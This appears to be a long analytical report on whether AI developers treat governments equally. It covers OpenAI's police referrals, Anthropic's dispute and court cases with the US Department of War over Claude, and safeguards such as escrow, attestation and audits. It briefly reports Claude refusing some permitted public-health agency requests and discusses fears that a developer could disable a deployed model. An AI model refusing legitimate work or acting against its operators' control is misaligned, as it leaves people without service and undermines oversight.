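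In a Brazilian case that went through a different channel, a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo told ChatGPT over nearly two months that he wanted to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested him on 19 June 2026. He spent 54 days in custody and had not been charged when BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) appeared in September. Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once somebody starts to carry it out. His lawyer says that he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. According to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

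OpenAI may well have saved a child's life. But an American agency learned of the danger before Brazil did, and Brazil depended on that agency to pass on the warning.

The same threshold can also have different consequences for users. A referral in Canada may lead to a visit from the police, while a referral in a country whose police torture suspects could lead to torture. When a government asks for data, OpenAI requires the request to be consistent with international human-rights norms. Its April post sets no such condition for referrals and names no police forces that OpenAI would refuse to contact.

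Rijo reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026, more than the content requests it received in the previous six months. OpenAI did not disclose which countries the referrals went to or how many led to charges. It has promised a report on community safety every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to counting referrals by country.

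## Can a developer work for one military and stay neutral toward other states?

A developer could apply the same rules to every country's police and still give one country's army help that it would refuse to others. The best-documented case is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. Two courts examined it, and the case files include months of emails between the two sides. Anthropic lost the department's business because it refused two uses of its Claude models, but it had agreed to almost everything else the American armed forces wanted.

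### Claude on classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department had access to Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, through Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin recounts this undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After 18 months of vetting, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it signed the agreement worth up to $200 million.

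Anthropic gave the department a looser usage policy than it gave its ordinary customers, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Brad Smith's 2017 pledge would have ruled out offensive operations. If the United States were state A in the power grid example, Anthropic's policy would have allowed it to ask Claude Gov to look for flaws in B's grid.

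The policy kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Both were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude, and it could not read the risk scores recorded by the monitoring tool in Claude Gov.

### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

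Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two exceptions. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose targets alone, and he offered to work with the department to make such systems safer. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic could therefore want to prevent a use that was lawful.

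According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department and Anthropic disagreed mainly about whether a supplier could hold the department to those limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

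The distrust grew after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and an Anthropic executive then asked a contractor about Claude's role. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the contractor as Palantir, a data-analysis company, citing media reports in the court record. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that he did not object to the use. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the operation.

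### The ban and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from defence work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger to the armed forces and the other as essential to them.

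Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that needed time to replace it up to six months. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers it covered only their use of Claude in work for the department. That same morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

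The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. By September it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers and had begun using frontier models adapted for military work, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts and got opposite results.

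| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can pose the risk** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| **What that person might do** | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate a product |
| **What it covers** | National-security systems | Information technology that agencies and their contractors use |
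| **Court** | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| **Ruling** | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion lawful, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which Congress wrote with hostile foreign suppliers in mind. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had not given it a hearing beforehand. Her ruling covered Trump's and Hegseth's announcements as well as the designation. But she accepted that the department could buy AI from anyone it liked, so Anthropic won no right to the contract.

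The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns only section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on regulation. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. As for the lack of notice, they reasoned that an earlier hearing would have made no difference because Anthropic had since put its case to the department and lost.

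On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under section 4713 stands in the meantime.

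### Why the power to change a model counted as a risk

Michael originally warned, in a memo on 2 March, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found that the company had no means of doing so. Once Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot access, alter or shut down that model, and the model does not change by itself. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would test before using. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

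The appeals judges' reasoning did not depend on a kill switch. Katsas reasoned that an army has to replace its models as better ones appear and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Each new version would come from Anthropic, which decides during training what the model will refuse. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. On those definitions, training a model to refuse a task is enough, even if the motive is good.

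The judges had some evidence of refusals, since Claude turned down some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. But the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The majority worried more broadly that the department could not predict what the next version would do. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

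This reasoning is weak because it applies to every developer that trains refusals into a model, as all the leading ones do. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, read the law as aimed at deceptive acts by people who mean harm, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly complains of uncertainty for contractors. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government, argued after Lin's decision that a company creates uncertainty for the armed forces when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an important tool.

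Under the ruling, a developer that keeps to one kind of neutrality risks losing its home state's military as a customer. Suppose an American developer stated in advance that its model would refuse to look for flaws in any state's civilian power grid, whoever asked, and trained the model to apply that rule to A and B alike. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could cite that refusal as grounds to exclude the company from defence work.

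Foreign governments have more reason than the Pentagon to worry about a supplier's control over its models. The Pentagon held copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off and tested each version first. A French ministry that uses Claude over the internet has neither protection, as the June export controls showed.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 27 February, within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had red lines on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. After criticism, it published revised wording on 2 March, under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". This restriction also covered tracking people with data bought from commercial brokers, the practice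 that worried Amodei.

OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's. It bars OpenAI's system from directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control. The department's directive on these weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves officials to decide what is appropriate. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. It also kept the model on cloud servers, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff involved. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a message to employees, and later apologised for the message's tone.

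Google began supplying its Gemini models to GenAI.mil in December 2025. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had agreed to classified use for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly says that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If that account is right, Google has stated how it wants the system to be used but cannot enforce those limits.

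In February, according to Axios, Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, with no reported exceptions. *The Intercept* later sued for records of the four companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Drawing on those records, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes all four relationships, including Anthropic's, as close.

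A developer could not easily treat governments equally by offering them all "any lawful use." The Pentagon uses the phrase to mean lawful under American law. If a developer offered every government any use that its own law allowed, two rival states could use the model to plan attacks on each other. Those terms would be even-handed, but few developers would want to sell on them. If "lawful" always meant lawful under American law, foreign armies would have to accept American rules for their own operations.

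### Allied militaries

Google has the widest known business with America's allies. In 2025 it won a cloud contract with the British defence ministry reportedly worth £400 million, and a NATO agency chose its cloud software for a system that can run disconnected from the internet. Germany's armed forces also chose a disconnected version. These contracts are mainly for computing services, so they do not show whether the three customers can use Gemini in combat on the same terms as the Pentagon.

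OpenAI was considering a contract for NATO's unclassified networks in March 2026, according to the company. Anthropic launched Claude Gov for American customers only. xAI's best-known foreign government deal, with Saudi Arabia, covers data centres and the use of its Grok models and is not a military agreement. Meta went further in public than any of them, opening its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024 and then to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added several other allies, including Japan and South Korea. Since Llama has open weights, other armies could already download it, and Chinese researchers linked to China's military had done so. Meta's permission therefore mattered mostly to customers who cared about its licence.

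These offers follow alliances. A Japanese officer can get services that a Chinese officer cannot, and an American officer can get models that a Japanese officer may not know exist. A developer could say it treats all democracies, or all American allies, equally, but none of these companies has published a standard a government could meet to get the Pentagon's terms. The preference isn't limited to American companies. Mistral signed a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry at the end of 2025, and its models run on infrastructure that France controls.

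### Whom the surveillance exception protects

Anthropic's refusal to help with mass surveillance covered Americans but not foreigners such as Canadians or Kenyans. Amodei wrote in his February statement that Anthropic supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", and the company's terms for the department allowed some intelligence collection.

One reason for drawing the line there is that a government can arrest, prosecute and intimidate the people it governs, and can use what it learns about them to stay in office. In an essay in January, Amodei called for a hard line "against AI abuses within democracies". Foreign intelligence, by contrast, is an ordinary activity of states, and some of it helps to prevent attacks. An agency that monitors foreign governments would have little reason to buy a model that refused to help.

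Readers outside the United States asked whether Amodei's statement meant that mass surveillance of foreigners was acceptable. They had a good point, because foreigners already have fewer protections. They cannot vote out the American government, and section 702 lets its agencies target them but not Americans. Anthropic added a safeguard for Americans, who already had the most protection. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by Brazil and Germany that expressed concern about surveillance both within and across borders.

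Anthropic could have drawn the line elsewhere, allowing targeted spying on foreign officials and armies but forbidding bulk collection on whole populations, wherever they live. Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance of civilians, which it applied to Israel's Unit 8200, does not mention nationality. Anthropic's general usage policy may restrict ordinary customers more tightly, but the line it drew in its negotiations with the Pentagon protected only Americans.

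A developer could also make the exception even-handed on paper by promising not to help any government spy on its own people in bulk. A and B could still spy on each other's people. But if only A's agencies can buy the intelligence version of the model, only B's people are exposed. OpenAI's wording has the same effect, since it protects "U.S. persons and nationals" from the one government that signed the contract.

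The weapons exception is less one-sided, since it applies whatever the target's nationality and would protect an Iranian soldier or a bystander in Yemen as much as an American. But Amodei justified it mostly by the danger an unreliable product poses to American troops and civilians, and he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. People abroad can therefore expect this protection to last only until the models improve.

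### Claude and the strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's ban. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using Claude for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. *The Washington Post* then reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Both newspapers relied on anonymous sources.

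Official statements support part of this account. Fox News reports that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans make the final decisions. On 5 March Amodei wrote that Anthropic's most important priority was to keep American forces from losing important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". He promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed. In April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, its judges wrote that the department had used Claude in connection with various military operations since 2024 (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

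Claude therefore very likely helped American forces in the war, but the public evidence does not show which targets it proposed or how carefully people checked them. Anthropic may not know either, since it cannot see the department's prompts. A developer in that position cannot assure a third country that its model had no part in a particular strike.

Anthropic was not neutral in this war by the standard of non-participation, and it did not claim to be. It supported American operations and said it was proud of its earlier work for American troops. Equal treatment is hard to test here, because American sanctions would have stopped the company from offering Iran anything comparable. The dispute with Hegseth is good evidence of independence on two points, because Anthropic risked a lot of business over them. Its court filings put the possible loss at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars,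 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But a government in conflict with the United States could still expect the American military to use Anthropic's models against it.

### When a company becomes a target

Iran also treated American technology companies as part of the war. On 1 March drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to another, in Bahrain, damaged it, the company confirmed. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. Some banks and payment companies in the Gulf had outages.

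The damage is well established, but Iran's reason for the strikes is less clear. Fars, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, said Iran had attacked the Bahrain site to learn what role such centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work. That suggests Iran did not know whether the site handled military work.

Under article 52 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but most governments and lawyers accept the definition as binding on every state.

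A data centre usually passes the first test only through its use. If a server hall in Dubai ran the model that was choosing targets in Iran, it would contribute to military action in much the same way as a command post. The second test is harder for the attacker to meet, because destroying the hall might achieve nothing if the army's work would move to another data centre within seconds. An attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians, which could be serious if a hospital and several banks use the same building. Under Article 52, an attacker in doubt must presume that a normally civilian object is not in military use, although the United States disputes that this binds states outside the protocol. On the public evidence, Iran had no good legal case for hitting the Amazon sites.

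Under the law of war, having an army as a customer does not make a whole company a target. Whether a building is a military objective depends on what it is used for, so Anthropic's head office would not become one just because Claude runs on a classified network elsewhere. The United States takes a wider view than most states of what contributes to war, and includes some industries that fund it. An adversary that adopted this view could argue for attacking companies whose only connection to the fighting is financial.

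A developer's employees are civilians, and they lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause harm, would cause that harm directly, and is done to support one side against the other. Training a general model in San Francisco is too remote from any particular attack to count. An engineer who adjusts a targeting system for that night's strikes is much closer to direct participation, which matters for developers that promise the armed forces continuing support from their staff.

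Hague Convention V would not help an American developer much when the United States is fighting. Its lenient rules for private suppliers cover citizens of neutral states, and the developer would then belong to a belligerent state.

A promise of neutrality would give a data centre little legal protection, because that protection depends on how an army uses the data centre. A company that sells nothing to any army could lose its servers because another customer in the same building sells to one. Such distinctions mattered less in Iranian threats. In March the Tasnim news agency, which is close to the Revolutionary Guards, published a list of possible targets that included regional offices and facilities of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. In early April the Guards threatened OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi.

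## What could make a promise of equal treatment believable?

A developer gains from promising equal treatment when it signs a contract with a foreign ministry, but it may later gain more from breaking the promise under pressure from its home state. The promise is a credible commitment if others expect the developer to keep it even then. Economists worked out the main ways to make such commitments decades before AI models were sold.

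### Giving up the freedom to cheat

The classic account of what makes a promise believable is *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or find partners, because lenders and partners would have no remedy if it cheated.

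A company can also stake its reputation on a promise, but only if outsiders can see both the promise and the outcome. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which gave aid to Europe after the Second World War, said it would give more money to countries with sound policies. But it had not fixed what each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have checked whether a country had received extra. Outsiders also couldn't check a developer's promise of "equal" support to every ministry if the developer didn't describe the normal level of support.

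Sometimes the best protection against a demand is being unable to meet it. In Schelling's example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island useless. Companies that keep no copy of their customers' encryption keys do something similar, because they can't decrypt the data even if ordered to.

The Stuart kings of England had trouble borrowing because lenders could not make them repay. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes a forced loan of £111,891 in 1604 and 1605, nominally for one year, of which the Crown still owed more than £20,000 at the end of 1609. A ruler can earn trust by repaying every time, but North and Weingast found that this seldom lasted, because a king who might lose his throne in a war cared little about future loans. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could not change the terms of its agreements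 without the consent of Parliament, which represented the wealthy. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years.

Stasavage (2002) argues in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* that giving more people a veto can make a promise more credible, depending on those people's own interests.

An AI developer's good record with foreign customers is the weakest guarantee during a confrontation with its home state, when those customers most need one. Lenders to the Stuart kings faced a similar problem, because a king who needed money for a war had more reason to break his promises, even if doing so damaged his reputation.

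### When a promise survives pressure

A company that cares only about money will keep its promise under pressure if

**p × L > S**

Here p is the chance that outsiders discover a breach, L is what the company would lose if they did, and S is the penalty that the government pressing the company can impose if it refuses.

In an invented example, the home state asks a developer to pass on a foreign ministry's prompts and threatens to cancel $5 billion of business if it refuses, so S is $5 billion. If foreign customers found out that it had complied, they would withdraw $10 billion of business, so L is $10 billion. With a 0.3 chance of discovery, cheating has an expected cost of $3 billion, so the developer hands over the prompts. With a 0.8 chance, the expected cost is $8 billion, so it refuses. The developer's character is the same in both cases, and its decision changes only because outsiders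 are more likely to catch it.

The home state can cancel its contracts at once, while foreign customers may take years to leave. A developer short of cash might therefore count the later losses at half their value. Even with a 0.8 chance of discovery, it would then put the expected cost of cheating at only $4 billion and give in to the home state.

A binding order with severe penalties defeats the promise. In 2008 the US government sought to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day, with the fine doubling every week, according to DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014). After thirteen weeks the total would pass $14 billion, which is more than L in the example. The developer would obey even if customers were certain to find out.

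Secrecy also lowers p. Feeney (2014) reports in *Yahoo faced huge fines for ignoring government data demands* that the roughly 1,500 pages of documents on Yahoo's case came out six years later. L may also shrink, since customers tend to forgive a company that had no choice.

The condition leaves out a company's principles. Anthropic risked a great deal of money over two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude, and its leaders may have valued those restrictions for their own sake. But a foreign government can observe contracts, laws and machines much more easily than executives' principles. A useful safeguard therefore has to make a breach more likely to be discovered, raise the penalty for one, limit what the home state can threaten, or leave the company with nothing to hand over or switch off.

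### Open weights and self-hosting

A developer that publishes its model's weights no longer has to promise access to that version. A ministry can download the weights, run the model on its own computers and keep it whatever happens between its country and the developer's. The developer also can't see the ministry's data, because the prompts stay on those computers.

Releasing a model's weights does less to make refusals equal across states. Every state starts with the same file, so the developer cannot quietly give Tokyo a franker version than Seoul. But only states with a skilled team can remove the refusals. The developer also gives up all control over military use.

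Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports Dario Amodei's objection that once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models see these same facts as the models' main advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from closed models, so they have an interest in stricter rules for open ones, but Amodei describes the trade-off correctly.

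The ministry must still trust whoever trained the model, because it has no good way to rule out a hidden loyalty. It also depends on the developer to publish the next version, and the American government might make new versions of Chinese models harder to get. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones and that officials would look into them, although the administration was still working out what those standards should be. If Washington restricted Chinese models, a foreign ministry would keep its copy of the model, but an American cloud company might stop hosting it.

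A government can host a model itself even if the weights are not open. The Pentagon runs copies of Claude that Anthropic cannot switch off, and a foreign government could ask for the same arrangement. The developer would have to trust that government not to leak the weights, and the developer's home state could block their export. Microsoft, which sells some of the necessary equipment, announced support in February 2026 for running large AI models on customers' own hardware with no outside connection (Microsoft, 2026). An offline model cannot be shut down remotely, but someone has to bring in each update by hand.

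### Copies in escrow and local trustees

A developer that wants to keep its weights secret could put them in escrow by depositing a copy with a third party, who releases it if the developer stops serving its customers. Escrow protects the customers' access, and also their data if they then run the model themselves. It doesn't address refusals or military use.

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend services. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company would put these arrangements in place "if we ever find ourselves losing" in court, according to Fortune. The promise covers the software that runs Microsoft's cloud. No leading developer is publicly known to have made the same promise for a closed frontier model.

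The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, runs a comparable reserve for reactor fuel. It owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan and can sell it, on conditions it set in advance, to a member state whose supply fails for political reasons. An international body could hold model weights on similar terms. Unlike uranium, a deposited model may be obsolete within a year, so the developer would have to keep depositing new versions.

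The home state could stop those deposits. A rule issued under President Biden in January 2025 would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, but a later government could revive it. Schelling also warned that a commitment to a third party may only move the bargaining to that party. If the copy is in Zurich, Washington can put pressure on Switzerland, as it did over trade with the Soviet bloc.

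A trustee cloud goes further, because a local company runs the service day to day. In France, Capgemini and Orange set up Bleu to offer Microsoft's cloud under French control. Delos, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, is doing the same for the German public sector. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced plans to offer OpenAI's models to German public bodies through Delos, so a German company would operate the data centre running an American frontier model.

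A trustee can protect data if the American company has no way to reach it, because the CLOUD Act covers only data that the company holds or controls. A trustee is less able to guarantee continued access. Bleu could keep running if Microsoft had to withdraw, but without security updates its software would become riskier to use every month. Customers must also trust the trustee and its government, so a Moroccan ministry using Bleu would replace some of its dependence on Washington with dependence on Paris.

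An earlier German experiment shows the commercial problem. In 2016 Microsoft opened a German cloud in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customers' data. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and lacked some of its features. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021.

### Customer-held keys and sealed computers

Customers can also keep the encryption keys themselves. Since 2025 Microsoft has let European customers store keys in hardware that they control. heise's *Sovereign by customer request* lists Utimaco of Germany, Thales of France and Futurex of the United States as the hardware makers Microsoft works with. Stanciuc's *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended this to the master key in October 2026.

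Such keys protect stored files. If Microsoft receives an American order for a ministry's archive, it can hand over only encrypted data unless the ministry's key is in use on Microsoft's servers at the time. The keys cannot protect prompts, because a hosted model has to read them, and they do nothing to keep a service running.

Confidential computing can protect prompts while a model processes them. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that the machine's operator cannot see. When the program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the code, a short number that changes if even one character is altered, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer's computer checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and sends the prompt only if both checks pass. This process, called attestation, gives cryptographic proof of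 what code is running.

Apple has used a version of this since 2024 for AI requests that an iPhone cannot handle alone. It publishes the software that its servers run, and iPhones send data only to servers running that software. Microsoft says its own version prevents anyone, including Microsoft, from reaching customers' data.

Attestation could also help with refusals, which few other safeguards do. If a developer published the fingerprints of its model and safety filters, ministries in Seoul and Tokyo could each confirm that they were using the same ones. Matching fingerprints would show that nobody had given Tokyo a different model, whereas a paired test finds only the biases that the testers think to look for. But the fingerprints could not show that the shared model was fair to both, or rule out that the developer had built another version for its own army.

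The customer must still trust the chip makers, chiefly Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American. If the US government could force one of them to sign a false fingerprint, the check would be worthless. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server extracts the secret keys and forges attestations, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. A cloud company acting on a government order has that access to its own servers. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against a curious employee than against a determined state, and it cannot stop the developer from switching the service off.

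### Published rules, logs and audits

Rules and logs make a breach easier to discover. A developer could publish which customers it has cut off and why, what its models refuse, how it answered each country's demands for data, and which armed forces have special terms. Schelling advises leaving as little room for judgement as possible, because others will notice a loophole and trust the promise less. A promise to supply every government with the same model on the same day, except where the law forbids it, is easier to check than a promise to treat all governments fairly.

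Regular logs also let a developer build trust in small cases before a large one arises. Schelling recommends this for any promise that can be split into parts. North and Weingast's history suggests that such trust has limits, since a king who repaid small loans in peacetime might still default in a war.

Outsiders must trust the developer to record everything. Microsoft has started to offer a stronger safeguard for one kind of event, its engineers' remote logins to European customers' systems. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's Data Guardian tool has a European partner oversee these logins, and that a second tool keeps a record that nobody can change without detection. Such a record can reveal altered entries but not events that were never recorded. A developer under a gag order would also have to leave the order out of its record.

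An outside auditor can look for what a developer's own account leaves out. Microsoft promised in 2025 to hire one to check its commitments to Europe. For an AI developer, an audit of equal treatment would have to cover the training data, every version of the model and the contracts with each government, including the home state's secret ones. Home-state officials would probably refuse to show the secret contracts to a foreign auditor. The company also usually pays the auditor, so a foreign ministry has to consider whether the auditor is more afraid of displeasing the company than the ministry.

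American legislators are considering audits for a different purpose. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the findings, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement. Such a law would give auditors access to frontier models, but it would not require them to test whether the models serve Brazil as well as they serve the United States.

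### Promises to go to court

In its April 2025 commitments, Microsoft promised to contest any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, "including by pursuing litigation in court". It said it would write the promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, making it binding on the company and its subsidiaries. A French ministry could then sue Microsoft for failing to contest such an order, an example of what Schelling called the right to be sued.

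*The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers*, a critical post on the flyingpenguin blog, points out that the promise covers a shutdown of Microsoft's European operations, which has never happened, but not the loss of a single account, which happened to Karim Khan at the International Criminal Court. The contracts would also not cover the court, because it is neither a national government nor the European Commission.

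The post's other complaint, that Smith's pledge ignores demands for data, is less fair. Microsoft has separately committed to challenge demands for European public-sector and business data wherever it has legal grounds, and to compensate customers if it discloses their data in breach of EU law. But the post cites 115 warrants in six months for content stored outside the United States, so demands for data come up much more often than a continental shutdown.

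Borghem (2025), in *Analysis of Microsoft's new "European digital commitments"*, argues that the package gives the appearance of action but leaves the real problems unsolved. Borghem works for Cleura, a European cloud company that competes with Microsoft, but the case records support part of the complaint. Yahoo went to court, lost, and had to hand over the data. A company that sues must usually obey the order in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. The order against Fable 5 took effect immediately, and Anthropic, which had made no promise like Microsoft's, did not sue.

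Litigation still helps modestly. It makes an order more public, gives judges a chance to stop an unlawful one, and takes up the government's time. A contract also lets a company tell Washington that it is obliged to fight the order. But Microsoft made the promise only to Europeans. If it has not offered South Korea or Kenya the same clause, the promise makes Microsoft more reliable for France but its treatment of governments less equal.

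### Owners and boards in several countries

Spreading a company across several states might stop any one of them from controlling it. The mildest version is a local board. Microsoft has appointed a board of European nationals to govern its European data centres. In November 2026 the American business-software company Workday announced a European entity whose board members will be EU citizens "legally bound to uphold European law" (Shepherd, 2026, *Workday to spin up new EU entity to safeguard Sovereign Cloud service*).

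These boards mainly protect data and access. European directors who obeyed an American order could end up in a European court, so they have their own reason to resist. But the American parent still owns the business and writes the software, and it can stop sending updates without asking the directors.

A company owned by several states from the start would be harder for any one of them to control. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers at several universities and institutes, proposes that countries pool computing, data and talent. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) presented it as a response to the concentration of AI capabilities. If Canada, Germany and France jointly owned a frontier developer, France could not change the developer's customer list alone.

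By Stasavage's argument, joint owners would defend a customer only if they had some interest in doing so, and these three would probably agree quite quickly to cut off Russia. A developer with staff and servers in three countries is also within reach of three sets of courts and police. Multinational ownership makes a developer less subject to one state's control, which helps the co-owners and perhaps friendly governments, but it offers much less to a government that all the owners distrust.

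### Limits on the home state

The surest protection against a binding order is a law that restricts when the government can issue one. The Atlantic Council wants published criteria and a written finding for blocking a model release, and a statute could add review by a judge. This would limit what the home state's officials could threaten. Such a law most resembles the settlement of 1688, when the Crown lost its power to change a bargain on its own.

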